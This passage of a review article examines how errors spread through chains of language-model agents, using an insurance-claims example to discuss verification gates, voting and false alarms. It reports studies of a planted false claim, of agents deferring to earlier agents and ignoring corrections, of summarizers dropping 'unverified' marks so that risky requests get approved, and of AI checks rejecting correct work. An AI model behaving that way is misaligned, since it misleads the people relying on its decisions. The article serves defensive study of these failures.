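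| Guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Guard that checks the order of calls | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The two guards kept the false claim out of most results, but mainly by stopping the system from producing a usable one. Removing a single claim does less damage than blocking a whole message, which probably explains most of the difference. The strict mode used nearly three times as many tokens as the fastest mode for a gain of five percentage points.

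Some results were worse than these averages. In one framework, with one wording of the planted claim, the fastest mode kept only 58% of results clean. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, so a user whose knowledge base lacks the relevant facts should expect worse results. When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but stopped the software from blocking or returning messages, only 3% of results were clean, about the same as with no defence, even though the software still used tokens on checks.

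The misread date contradicts nothing that the software has confirmed, so this system's fastest mode would tag it and send it on to the assessor. The strict mode would look for evidence, but it could correct the date only if someone had given it access to the claim form.

### Measuring how each agent responds to an error

An agent may reliably pass on wrong dates but correct wrong sums, so a single transmission rate can't describe it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each agent's response separately and then combine the measurements. They call this method Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

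The measurements come from paired runs of the same system on the same question, identical except for an error inserted into one of them. Another language model, the observer, compares the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores how far they differ, from 0 to 1, in each of four channels: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources, and irrelevance to the task.

From these scores, Yu and colleagues estimate two maps for each agent. The input-assembly map A describes how differences in the original material and in upstream messages change what the agent reads. The response map M describes how differences in what the agent reads change what it writes. Each map is a matrix, so it can represent an error in one channel leading to an error in another. In the insurance chain, the assessor's response map would cover the step from a wrong date to a wrong decision, and the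 letter writer's input-assembly map would reflect that the harness passes on only the decision.

To predict what an error will do, Yu and colleagues multiply the maps in the order in which the agents run. For two agents in sequence, an initial difference z produces a predicted final difference of

M₂A₂M₁A₁z

If every map halved the difference, one sixteenth would be left after two agents. When an error can travel by several routes, the method adds their contributions. It treats each repetition of a loop as a separate step, so the calculation always ends. The method therefore works for a one-way chain, where Xie and colleagues' growth condition gives no useful answer.

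Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows with three Qwen models. They measured the initial difference, predicted the final one, and ranked the test conditions by how strongly the system responded. The rank correlation between prediction and measurement averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A regression that predicted the final difference directly from the initial one averaged 0.47. Some of REPA's advantage may come from accounting for where the error entered. The regression pooled all the entry points of a workflow, so it gave the same prediction for the same initial difference wherever the error began.

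REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the response than at ranking responses. Its average error was about 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 for direct regression. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 across ten subject areas, but for questions on photosynthesis the average error was 0.39 even though the correlation was 0.82. An insurer could use the method to decide which of two designs is more sensitive to a wrong record, but not to estimate how many claims would go wrong. The scores measure how much the text changes, and a changed text may still lead to the right answer.

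The observer in the prediction experiment was also not fully blind, because its input included information about the inserted error, along with an instruction not to treat this as evidence. If the information influenced the observer anyway, it may have reported differences where the error would be expected to cause them. Yu and colleagues later checked their observer against other models using a different scoring method, but they acknowledge that this check doesn't validate the earlier scores.

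The accuracy results don't depend on those scores. When every agent that read the shared input received the same false material, average accuracy across the six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Agents with clean input can apparently outweigh or correct a misled agent. The insurance chain lacks this protection because the later agents never receive the claim form, so a mistake in the document reader's record misleads all of them.

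Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved documents. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used considerably more tokens, and was slightly more accurate on one model, slightly less accurate on another and clearly more accurate on the third. All of these runs used clean inputs, so the gain shows that evidence helps with ordinary questions but doesn't show that retrieval stopped an inserted error. The comparison also had no randomly chosen agent, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from REPA's choice.

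### What repeated rewriting removes

Errors don't always grow as text moves along a chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains on ten subjects, including DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Half of the chains had two agents and half had three, drawn from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote a new answer.

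Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into separate claims and scored them against reference facts, with a language model as a second judge. The resulting hallucination score runs from 0 (no sign of hallucination) to 1 (the worst possible). In the three-agent chains, the average score fell by about a third, from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

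These results are compatible because the hallucination score is an average over the claims in an answer. An agent can lower the score by deleting a doubtful claim or making it vaguer, without replacing it with a correct fact. Suppose an agent rewrote "a pipe burst on 3 April and the repair cost £4,800" as "a pipe burst in spring and caused several thousand pounds of damage". The new sentence would pass a check that looks only for false statements, but the assessor could no longer tell whether the policy covered the loss.

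Accuracy fell by only two percentage points, which is too little to show that rewriting generally destroys information. Jamshidi and colleagues also propose a formula in which each step retains a share of the information equal to one minus its hallucination score, so three steps with a score of 0.3 each would leave 34%. The formula is an assumption of their model, though, and the small measured drop in accuracy gives little reason to expect a loss that severe.

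Jamshidi and colleagues' results probably differ from Xie and colleagues' because of what the agents could check. Language models' training data includes a lot about photosynthesis and DNA, and every agent in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains had the original question, so later agents could recognise many mistakes from what they had learned in training. But no model has learned the date on which a particular pipe burst, and an error about a fact of this kind is more likely to reach nearly every agent, as the outdated notice did.

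An insurer can lose less information in rewriting by having the harness copy the date, the sum and the policy number from one record to the next, so the models write only the parts that need prose. Copying doesn't help if the date is already wrong.

### When agents agree too easily

An error can also spread when agents see one another's answers and treat agreement as evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose several assessors judge a claim in turn, and each would be right 70% of the time alone. The first two approve it. The third's own reading favours refusal, but it sees two judgements against its one and reasonably approves as well. It would have approved whatever its own reading, so its vote gives the fourth assessor no new evidence, and the fourth is in the same position as the third. If the mistakes are independent, the first two are both wrong 9% of the time, and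 every later assessor then repeats their error. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure would be higher for them.

Bajaj and colleagues argue that agents built on larger language models are more likely to repeat an earlier agent's error. They had agents in four roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, decide on 5,760 invented loan applications. Each agent saw the application and all earlier opinions. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

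The correction figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define "error correction", which might be a share of all decisions or only of wrong ones. Near-perfect agreement also doesn't prove that the agents deferred to one another, because four copies of a model may read a simple application the same way. Bajaj and colleagues could have tested this by reporting how often the agents agreed when they voted separately, but they report only the approval rates for that arrangement.

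Bajaj and colleagues' results on the order of the agents are better evidence of deference. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on which role spoke when. At least 1,250 applications must therefore have received different decisions under the two extreme orders, so in each of these cases one of the orders gave the wrong answer and the later agents let it stand. With the small model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4%. The range therefore shrank from 59 points with the small model to about 22 with the large one, although they write that sensitivity to order doesn't shrink with scale.

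The larger models in that study, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, are also old by now. In Barrak's three-step chains, critics built on commercial models repaired about 27% of the wrong answers they received, so capable models do sometimes correct one another. This evidence supports testing a chain with its agents in different orders, but it doesn't establish that a larger model makes a worse reviewer.

For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks in which a group of agents answered, read one another's answers and could revise their own. They built a classification of failures from the 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. It has six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and use of tools or evidence. A language model did most of the labelling.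 When people described 200 of the failures without seeing the categories, 98% of the problems they named fitted into one of the six.

Pitre and colleagues compared these failures with 500 discussions that ended correctly. Mistakes were common in both groups, and 91% of the successful discussions contained at least one.

| Problem | Share of successful discussions | Share of failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
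| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persists | 8% | 60% |
| Failure to recover | 37% | 94% |

The last row is partly true by definition, because a group that makes a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover from it. The labelling may also have widened the gaps, because it began with a summary of what had gone wrong for the failed discussions, while a model that didn't know the outcome labelled the successful ones. The equal rates of faulty reasoning are more informative, since they suggest that the groups differed more in what they did after a mistake than in how often they made one.

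In the first round, agents mostly made individual mistakes of reasoning or framing. In the second, once they had read one another's answers, problems of consensus became more common. In later rounds, the typical problem was a failure to correct what the group had already accepted. After a premature consensus, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as in comparable discussions, and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction.

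Changing the team did little to prevent this. Increasing its size from three agents to seven made faulty reasoning less common, but the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer, so failures did not drop significantly. Assigning roles had no detectable effect. The choice of model did not significantly change the rate of premature consensus either, which is some evidence against Bajaj and colleagues' claim about scale. However, the comparison used open models of moderate size and may have missed a small effect.

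Access to evidence made a much larger difference. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% and made premature consensus less frequent. If the insurer replaced its assessor with a panel of seven that all read the same wrong record, the panel would probably agree that the pipe burst before cover began. If the panel also had the claim form, at least one member might read the date differently, and the others could check that reading against the form.

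## Deciding where in the chain to check

An insurer could check only the letters and payments that leave its chain, check what every agent produces, or check some of the handoffs. A gate is a check at a handoff that can stop an intermediate output, correct it or send it back. Checking only the end takes the least work, but it can catch a mistake only if the final output still shows it, and the letter refusing the burst-pipe claim may not.

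### A false cost becomes a finding

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared checks at different points in a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a 300- to 500-word report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer can't consult the filings. After the researcher finished, software altered two or three figures for each of 140 questions, 346 in total. It changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

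Their example is Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's text gives $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% on the previous year, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the paragraph because it is internally consistent. These numbers imply that the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would mean a fall of about 4%. Correcting only the $71.2 billion would leave a false growth rate in the report, along with an explanation for a rise that hadn't happened. The example is probably an illustration, because the wrong figure is 12.8% above the true one, which is less than the software's minimum increase.

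Singh and Pawar then tried two methods of finding the false figures in each agent's output. In one, a language model, GPT-4o, judged the output without reference figures. In the other, a program compared the numbers with reference figures.

| Output checked | Found by the judge | Found by comparison | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
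| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline comes before the reviewer, which changes little. Singh and Pawar attribute it to the rewriting, which turns a figure that anyone could look up into a calculation and then into prose. Some of the decline may simply come from the writer leaving out false figures. In a later run without checks, a program found 96.8% of the false figures in the researcher's text but only 60.7% in the final report. A judge can't flag an omitted figure, although it may already have affected the growth rate. The later run used a different model, so the share of omitted figures may not be the same, but the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% probably reflects both disguised and missing errors.

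A stronger judge helps only up to a point. Singh and Pawar had four other models read the researcher's output, and the models found between 51% and 87% of the false figures. All four had more trouble with dollar amounts than with percentages. A percentage that is off by ten points often looks absurd, but a large company's costs can be overstated by a fifth and still look plausible.

### An end check that could not change anything

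The main experiment ran the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no false figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify", but their experiment varied both when the checks ran and whether they could act on errors. The early gates passed corrections on, while the end check could only detect errors. It couldn't correct a report, withhold it or send it back, so it couldn't have removed any false figures, and the 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check is presumably due to chance.

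An end check works much better when it can reject the result. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested such a check on agents that handled orders and refunds for a simulated shop. The model that had done the work read at most the last eight messages, then accepted or rejected the result. It rejected 83 of 137 failed runs and 16 of 92 correct ones. The share of runs in which a wrong result passed as complete fell from 57% to 21%. But about four in ten of the accepted results were still wrong, and the refunds and cancellations had already gone through when the check ran. *VReAct* (2026), which describes a design for agents with built-in checks, defines verification as requiring the controlling software to enforce the verdict, so that an agent can't treat it as advice.

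Singh and Pawar's gates also relied on reference values that a working system may lack. Each gate was a program that compared the numbers in a message with these values and allowed a difference of 2%. The similar program in their detection test took its reference values from the experts' answers, passages from the filings and the researcher's text from before the alteration. The paper doesn't list the sources for the gates. If they included the unaltered text, the gates had a clean copy of the message they were checking. An insurer has no list of correct answers for new claims. It does have the claim form, but a gate would have to read the form to use it, and could misread it as the document reader did.

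The fall in quality from 4.44 to 3.93 is also uncertain. The end check could not alter a report, so the version with it and the version with no check should have scored about the same, yet they differ by 0.28. Compared with the version with no check, the gates lowered quality by 0.23 points instead of 0.51. The rater had no reference figures either, and could give a high score to a fluent report about a cost increase that never occurred.

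### What the second and third gates added

The gate after the researcher caught 75.4% of the false figures, the one after the analyst 51.7%, and the one after the writer 10.7%. Singh and Pawar multiply the three miss rates to estimate how many errors escape every gate:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

In their own results, 23.1% of the 346 figures escaped all three gates. The researcher's gate caught about 261 and missed 85. All three gates together caught 266, so the two later gates caught only 5 of the 85, or about 6%. The formula implies they should have caught 48.

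The multiplication would be right if each miss rate covered only the errors that had escaped the earlier gates, but the researcher's gate had already flagged most of the figures in the 51.7%. All three gates used the same comparison, so a number in an unexpected format could get past all of them. Singh and Pawar compare their 10.6% with the 16.2% of false figures left in the final report and attribute the difference to reformatting, but the two percentages measure different things. About 80 figures escaped every gate and 56 remained in the reports, so at least 24 had dropped out or become unrecognisable without any gate flagging them.

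Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the researcher's gate, but they never ran the chain with that gate alone, so their results don't show that the others can be removed. Their stage-by-stage counts suggest that the later gates helped to enforce corrections. After the researcher's gate had flagged 261 figures, about 243 false figures were still in the analyst's output. Even if these included all 85 that the gate had missed, the analyst must have repeated at least 158 figures that the gate had marked as wrong. Some of the repeats may have been harmless, such as a sentence explaining that the cost was not $71.2 billion. In the writer's output, the share of false figures had fallen to 24.6%, compared with 65.9% in the chain without checks.

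### When the next agent ignores the correction

The gates in this experiment added a note to the message, marking the wrong figure, with an instruction for the next agent to use the right one. In 87 of 266 cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the correct one did not replace it, so the analysis lacked that figure. Singh and Pawar report a correction rate of 54.0% with gates, although the gates detected 76.9% of the errors. Without any check, the correction rate was 26.6%.

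Language models often fail to act fully on corrections. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found this resistance and ruled out several likely causes, including the model's confidence and its familiarity with the data. Changing how the models sampled their answers brought only modest gains.

The content of the correction can make a large difference, though. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models plan moves in a text game, with up to four attempts per game. When a program rejected a plan and reported only the original error, the better model won 28% of 50 games. Naming the faulty command and its position raised this to 36%, and also listing commands that would have been valid raised it to 72%. Feedback in plain prose worked about as well as a structured record. A game with a short list of legal moves is an easy case, but the result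 is consistent with the gaps in Singh and Pawar's reports. A gate that finds the misread date should therefore return "3 April 2026, from the date box on the form" instead of "date incorrect". Once the correct date is certain, it is better still for the harness to write it into the record itself, so that no agent has to follow an instruction.

Rejecting a bad value achieves little if nothing reliable can replace it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes a filter that kept nearly all corrupted tool results from reaching a small Qwen model. The model's answers improved only slightly, because it couldn't answer well without the tool. If the date on the claim form is illegible, the insurer needs a way to ask the owner for it, or the assessor will have to guess.

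Models can also drop warnings as they pass text along the chain. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested this with small models. It sent notes marked as unverified through a summarizer and a memory compressor to a model that approved or refused requests. With the mark intact, that model approved almost no risky requests, though it also refused many safe ones. The summarizer and the compressor often removed the mark and kept only the statement that someone had authorised the request. The approval rate for risky requests then rose to between 57% and 81%, depending on the approving model. A harness can prevent this loss by keeping the status of each fact in a separate field that no model rewrites.

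### Errors that begin later, and chains that branch

Singh and Pawar inserted every error directly after the researcher, so the gate there was bound to look best. That gate could not have caught a figure that the writer invented. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, inserted faults at every position in more than 100 workflows, many of them branching. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps often repaired them. The result for the last step is partly built into the method, because replacing that step's output replaces the answer. Steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable than others, but the number of steps that read a step's output made little difference.

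From this, Ro and colleagues derive an order for checking steps on a limited budget: the last step, then the first, then the steps in between that combine the most inputs. This gave more accurate results than random or evenly spaced checks with the same budget. Their software also lets the chain continue while a check is running and discards the later work if the check fails, which cut the total time by up to 49%. An insurer could let the chain draft a letter while a check is running, but should wait until the check passes before sending it.

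A branching workflow can also have a separate test for each part. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system in which a planner divides the task and writes the conditions that each part's output must meet, some as program code and some as instructions to a judge. If an output fails any condition, the worker tries again, and after three failed attempts the planner makes a new plan. With GPT-4.1 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, VERIMAP solved 40.5% of a set of hard programming tasks, compared with 28.4% when a general-purpose checker assessed each part. On olympiad mathematics the figures were 41.2% and 29.0%. But GPT-4.1 working alone scored 40.8% on the mathematics, so the specific checks there mostly made up for the accuracy lost by dividing the work.

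The same method did worse on questions that required searching documents when other models did the planning. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VERIMAP scored 64.6%, the general-purpose checker 79.0% and Claude alone 84.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model already does the task well, a good plan may be harder to produce than the answer. The number of checks may also have contributed. On these questions, the GPT-4.1 version ran about seven judge checks per task, and one failure was enough to reject a part. If each check independently rejected 5% of correct work, seven checks would reject 30% of it. AI-written checks do tend to err toward rejecting correct work. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that they accepted valid solutions less reliably than they rejected invalid ones in all 36 configurations tested.

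### Calculating whether a gate is worth its cost

The evidence so far suggests a rule based on expected costs. For one gate, let

- e be the probability that the output reaching it contains a harmful error
- d be the probability that the gate catches such an error and the chain then fixes it
- L be the average loss if the error gets past, and R the cost of fixing it at the gate
- c be the cost of running the check
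- f be the probability of a false alarm on a correct output, and F the cost of each false alarm.

The gate is worth having if

e × d × (L − R) > c + (1 − e) × f × F

L should leave out losses that later steps would prevent anyway. Zhang and colleagues use a similar calculation to find how large the loss per wrong result must be for a check to be worthwhile. Their calculation counts a correct result as a success even if the check withholds it, so it omits the loss from rejecting correct results, which is the last term in the formula above. Their check rejected 17% of correct results.

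Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of the document reader's records contain a harmful mistake, and that each mistake costs the insurer £500 in wrong payments, complaints and staff time. A gate compares each record with the form, at 10p per claim, and gets 90% of the mistakes fixed for £1 each. It also raises a false alarm on 3% of correct records, and each false alarm costs £4 of a clerk's time. On average, the gate saves £8.98 per claim after paying for the fixes, and costs 22p per claim including false alarms.

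The insurer then considers repeating the comparison after the assessor, when only 0.2% of claims still contain the mistake. If the repeat finds 6% of those, as the later gates did in Singh and Pawar's chain, it saves 6p per claim, which is less than the 10p it costs to run. An insurer that relied on the 51.7% reported for the analyst's gate would expect to save 52p per claim, and would add a gate that loses money. A different check at the same point can still be worthwhile, because the assessor makes its own mistakes. For example, one line of code can stop any burst-pipe payment above £4,000.

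### False alarms

With the same numbers, only about 38% of the gate's alarms are real, because correct records are far more common than wrong ones. Based on the figures in *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that look for false citations, only about one in six alarms from the most precise language-model checkers would be real if 2% of citations were wrong. Singh and Pawar found only one false alarm among 266 interventions, but their gates had reference values and their reports contained unusually many errors.

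A false alarm costs £4 if a clerk looks at the form, but about £500 if the harness automatically replaces the record with the gate's own reading, because a correct record then becomes a wrong one. With automatic replacement, the gate costs £14.80 per claim and saves £8.98, so the insurer would be better off without it. Automatic replacement saves money only if the false-alarm rate is below about 1.8%.

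False alarms also accumulate when a system scores many steps, because each score could stop a run that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (2025) treats this as a problem of repeated statistical testing and aims to limit the probability of flagging a successful run.

### The last moment before an action

Running the insurer's four agents again costs very little, so an error found late does little harm if nothing has left the office. The harness can also keep the document reader's record and compare it with the form at any time. Singh and Pawar's detection rates decline for checks of rewritten text, and a late check of the stored record avoids that problem. Above all, the comparison needs to happen before any action that the insurer can't undo. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checks of a whole plan before it starts, checks of each action before it happens, and checks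 of the record afterwards, which are the only ones that come too late to prevent harm.

The insurer needs a final gate before the refusal letter as well as before the bank transfer. Refused claims never reach the transfer, so a gate there alone would miss the owner who was refused because the document reader misread her date.

| Gate before | What it compares | Mistake it could catch | If the mistake gets past |
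|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor starts | Record with form and invoice | Misread date or sum | The insurer can rerun the later steps |
| The letter writer starts | Decision with record and policy | Payment above the limit | The insurer can rerun the later steps |
| The letter leaves | Letter with decision | Wrong sum or reason | The owner has already read it |
| The transfer leaves | Sum and account with decision and form | Wrong amount or payee | The money may be gone |

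Checks just before an action can be simple. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that inspects the commands an agent is about to run on a computer. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands, with false alarms on 10.0% of valid ones. Its most basic tests, including one for syntax, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. An insurer could let these basic tests block an action automatically and send the less certain alarms to a clerk.

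### Choosing which cases to check

Expensive checks don't have to run at every step. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent propose five actions at a step and choose the best. Without these checks, the agent solved 75.5% of tasks. Checking every step raised this to 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost, while checking only in the closing phase, about 4% of steps, raised it to 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. The accuracy differences are small enough to be chance, but the difference in cost is clear.

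If several assessors vote on each claim, the insurer might reserve an expensive check for close votes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) uses a mathematical model of nine voters to calculate when this goes wrong. Each voter errs 20% of the time on ordinary cases, and in 10% of cases all nine rely on the same flawed evidence. If that evidence misleads each voter 80% of the time, checking roughly the closest quarter of votes reduces the error rate from 11.6% to 7.9%, compared with 9.1% when the same number are checked at random.

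When the flawed evidence misleads each voter 90% of the time, checking close votes becomes less effective than checking at random, leaving 10.0% of decisions wrong compared with 9.4%. The best policy checks the unanimous decisions first, 24% of which are wrong, and lowers the error rate to 6.7%. All these figures assume a checker that errs only 2% of the time, even when the voters' evidence is flawed. A rule that checks only close votes would let through a panel's unanimous refusal based on the misread date. The insurer can find out how often this happens by checking a random sample of its claims, including those on which every assessor agreed.

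## Choosing a check that does not repeat the mistake

After deciding where to put its gates, an insurer has to decide what information each gate will use. The table groups checks by that information, with examples from the insurance chain.

| What the check consults | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules | The record has a date and a positive sum | A wrong date in the right format passes |
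| The same text, read again | The decision follows from the record | The second reader has the same wrong record |
| The original source | The record matches the form and the invoice | The checker misreads the form too, or the owner filled it in wrongly |
| The state of the outside world | The bank shows a £4,000 transfer to the owner | The transfer happened, but the insurer may not have owed it |
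| An executable test | The payment software gives the expected sum in every case someone wrote down | Nobody wrote down the case that goes wrong, or the expected sum is itself wrong |
| A formal proof | The software can never make a burst-pipe payment above £4,000 | The proved statement isn't quite what the insurer meant |

A proof gives the most certainty of any check in the table, but it would not help the owner whose date the document reader misread, because a rule about payments still holds when the date is wrong. The wording of the proved statement also matters, because "No burst-pipe payment exceeds £4,000" still allows two payments of £4,000 on one claim.

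The original source is the first item in the table that could reveal the misread date. But to settle which day the owner meant, the checker needs another fact, such as the date on the plumber's invoice or the owner's answer by phone.

### Three answers and a majority

Taking a majority vote among several models is a way of reading the same text again. Suppose three assessors each get 5% of claims wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

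3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. The vote removes about six errors in seven.

Now suppose that 4% of claims mislead all three assessors, perhaps because the record is wrong, and that each assessor also makes independent mistakes on about 1% of the rest. Each assessor is still wrong about 5% of the time, so testing them separately would show no difference from the earlier case. But the majority is now wrong on 4.03% of claims, so the vote removes only about one error in five. Adding more assessors who are misled by the same claims would not bring the error rate below 4%.

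The kind of answer also affects whether a vote exposes mistakes. When assessors can only approve or refuse a claim, all the wrong answers are the same and can form a majority. Independent mistakes about a sum of money will often differ and leave no majority, which at least gives the harness a reason to stop.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well when mistakes are close to independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got every one right.

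MAKER used separate calls for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The harness kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead of every other answer.

To see why a lead of k votes is so effective, suppose that each call is right with probability p, and that all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping all the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). That is ((1 − p)/p)^k times the original probability, whatever w is. The wrong answer's total chance of winning is therefore ((1 − p)/p)^k times the right answer's. One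 of the two eventually wins, so

P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.95 and k = 3, the fraction (0.05/0.95)³ is about 0.000146, so each step is right 99.985% of the time. By the product rule, a chain of 1,000 such steps is right about 86% of the time, compared with practically never without voting. Each step takes about 3.3 calls on average. Every extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 19 times rarer, so with a lead of six, a chain of a million steps would be right about 98% of the time. MAKER needed a lead of only three because GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was around 1 in 1,000 on answers of normal length.

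The steps also have to be small, because votes accumulate only if calls return identical answers. If each call handled 100 moves and got each move right 95% of the time, only 0.6% of answers would have every move right. Each move would then cost about 160 times as much as with one move per call, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

Even in this puzzle, the mistakes weren't fully independent. In the full experiment, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence predicts, and one step took 18 rounds. This didn't show up in a trial on 10,000 steps, where two runs never failed on the same step. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these double errors by discarding any answer that was overlong or badly formatted, since both seemed to be signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Many harnesses instead repair a badly formatted answer, so they may keep one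 that is wrong in other ways.

### What the puzzle supplied

Towers of Hanoi has several properties that most office work lacks. The position contains everything a player needs to know, and under the supplied strategy every position has exactly one right move. Right answers are therefore identical, so a program can count them. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step in advance, which let them measure p and choose k before starting the full run. They deliberately tested whether models could carry out a correct plan, and did not address how to find a plan or divide a task into steps.

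In the insurance chain, a correct letter can be worded in many ways, and the assessor's record may lack the fact that decides the claim. The larger problem is that p varies from claim to claim. Suppose the document reader misreads 03/04/2026 as 4 March in 70% of attempts and gets it right in the other 30%. With a required lead of three votes, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + (0.7/0.3)³), or 7%, that voting selects the right date. Voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong, and an average accuracy of 95% over all claims could easily hide a group of claims like this one.

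The method might still suit a narrow step such as copying the total from a printed invoice, where every call receives the invoice and a program can compare the answers exactly. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper, classifies MAKER's voting as random redundancy, which it treats separately from sound local checks. It excludes debate between models from its main analysis because models can argue persuasively for something false.

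### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, claim that voting achieves similar reliability in office work. Their system, developed at the company Lyzr, splits a job into small actions and gives each to five inexpensive models. Software groups answers with similar meanings and picks the largest group, or asks up to eight more models if the vote is too divided. They tested the system on financial documents, customer-support requests and contracts, and report 3.4 wrong actions per million, compared with 50,000 for one small model. They also report 80% lower costs.

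The name comes from a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million, and the reported result matches that standard exactly in all three areas. The results don't include the number of actions tested. It would take about 880,000 actions without an error to be 95% confident of a rate that low, so the figure looks more like it was calculated from the target than measured by counting mistakes.

The stopping rule also makes the figure hard to believe for yes-or-no decisions. If each model is independently wrong 5% of the time, at least four of the first five will be wrong in about 30 of every million decisions. The software then treats the vote as settled and doesn't ask any more models. A 3–2 split also meets the stated threshold of 60% of the votes, although the text gives 3–2 as an example of a contested vote. If the software accepts such splits, the error rate is about 1,160 per million.

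Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. If ρ is the correlation between two models' errors and P is the error rate of the vote under independence, their theorem limits the error rate to

(1 − ρ)P + ρp

The paper reports a correlation ρ of about 0.08 for models from different families. With p at 5%, the second term of the theorem's upper limit is 0.4% on its own, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate could be lower, but the theorem does not support a rate of 3.4 per million. The paper concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but the formula it uses gives one minus the tolerable correlation. For 13 models, the theorem guarantees at most 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

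### Models that make the same mistakes

Using models from different developers should make their errors less alike, but perhaps not enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They did so substantially more often when they shared a developer or a base architecture, and also when each was accurate overall. An insurer that replaces three mediocre assessors with three excellent ones will therefore see fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain may get past a vote.

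Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is close to the right one, accurate models may all choose it when they err, and the measure doesn't adjust for this because it counts all wrong answers alike. A vote among the models fails whether or not the questions cause the agreement.

Patel and colleagues measured something different: the correlation between two models failing on the same action, not whether they then give the same wrong answer. They also report that similar models fail together more often, with a correlation of 0.42 for repeated calls to one model, 0.18 when they varied the randomness of its answers, and 0.08 across model families. These figures come from a company that sells agents, and from the same tests that produced the doubtful 3.4.

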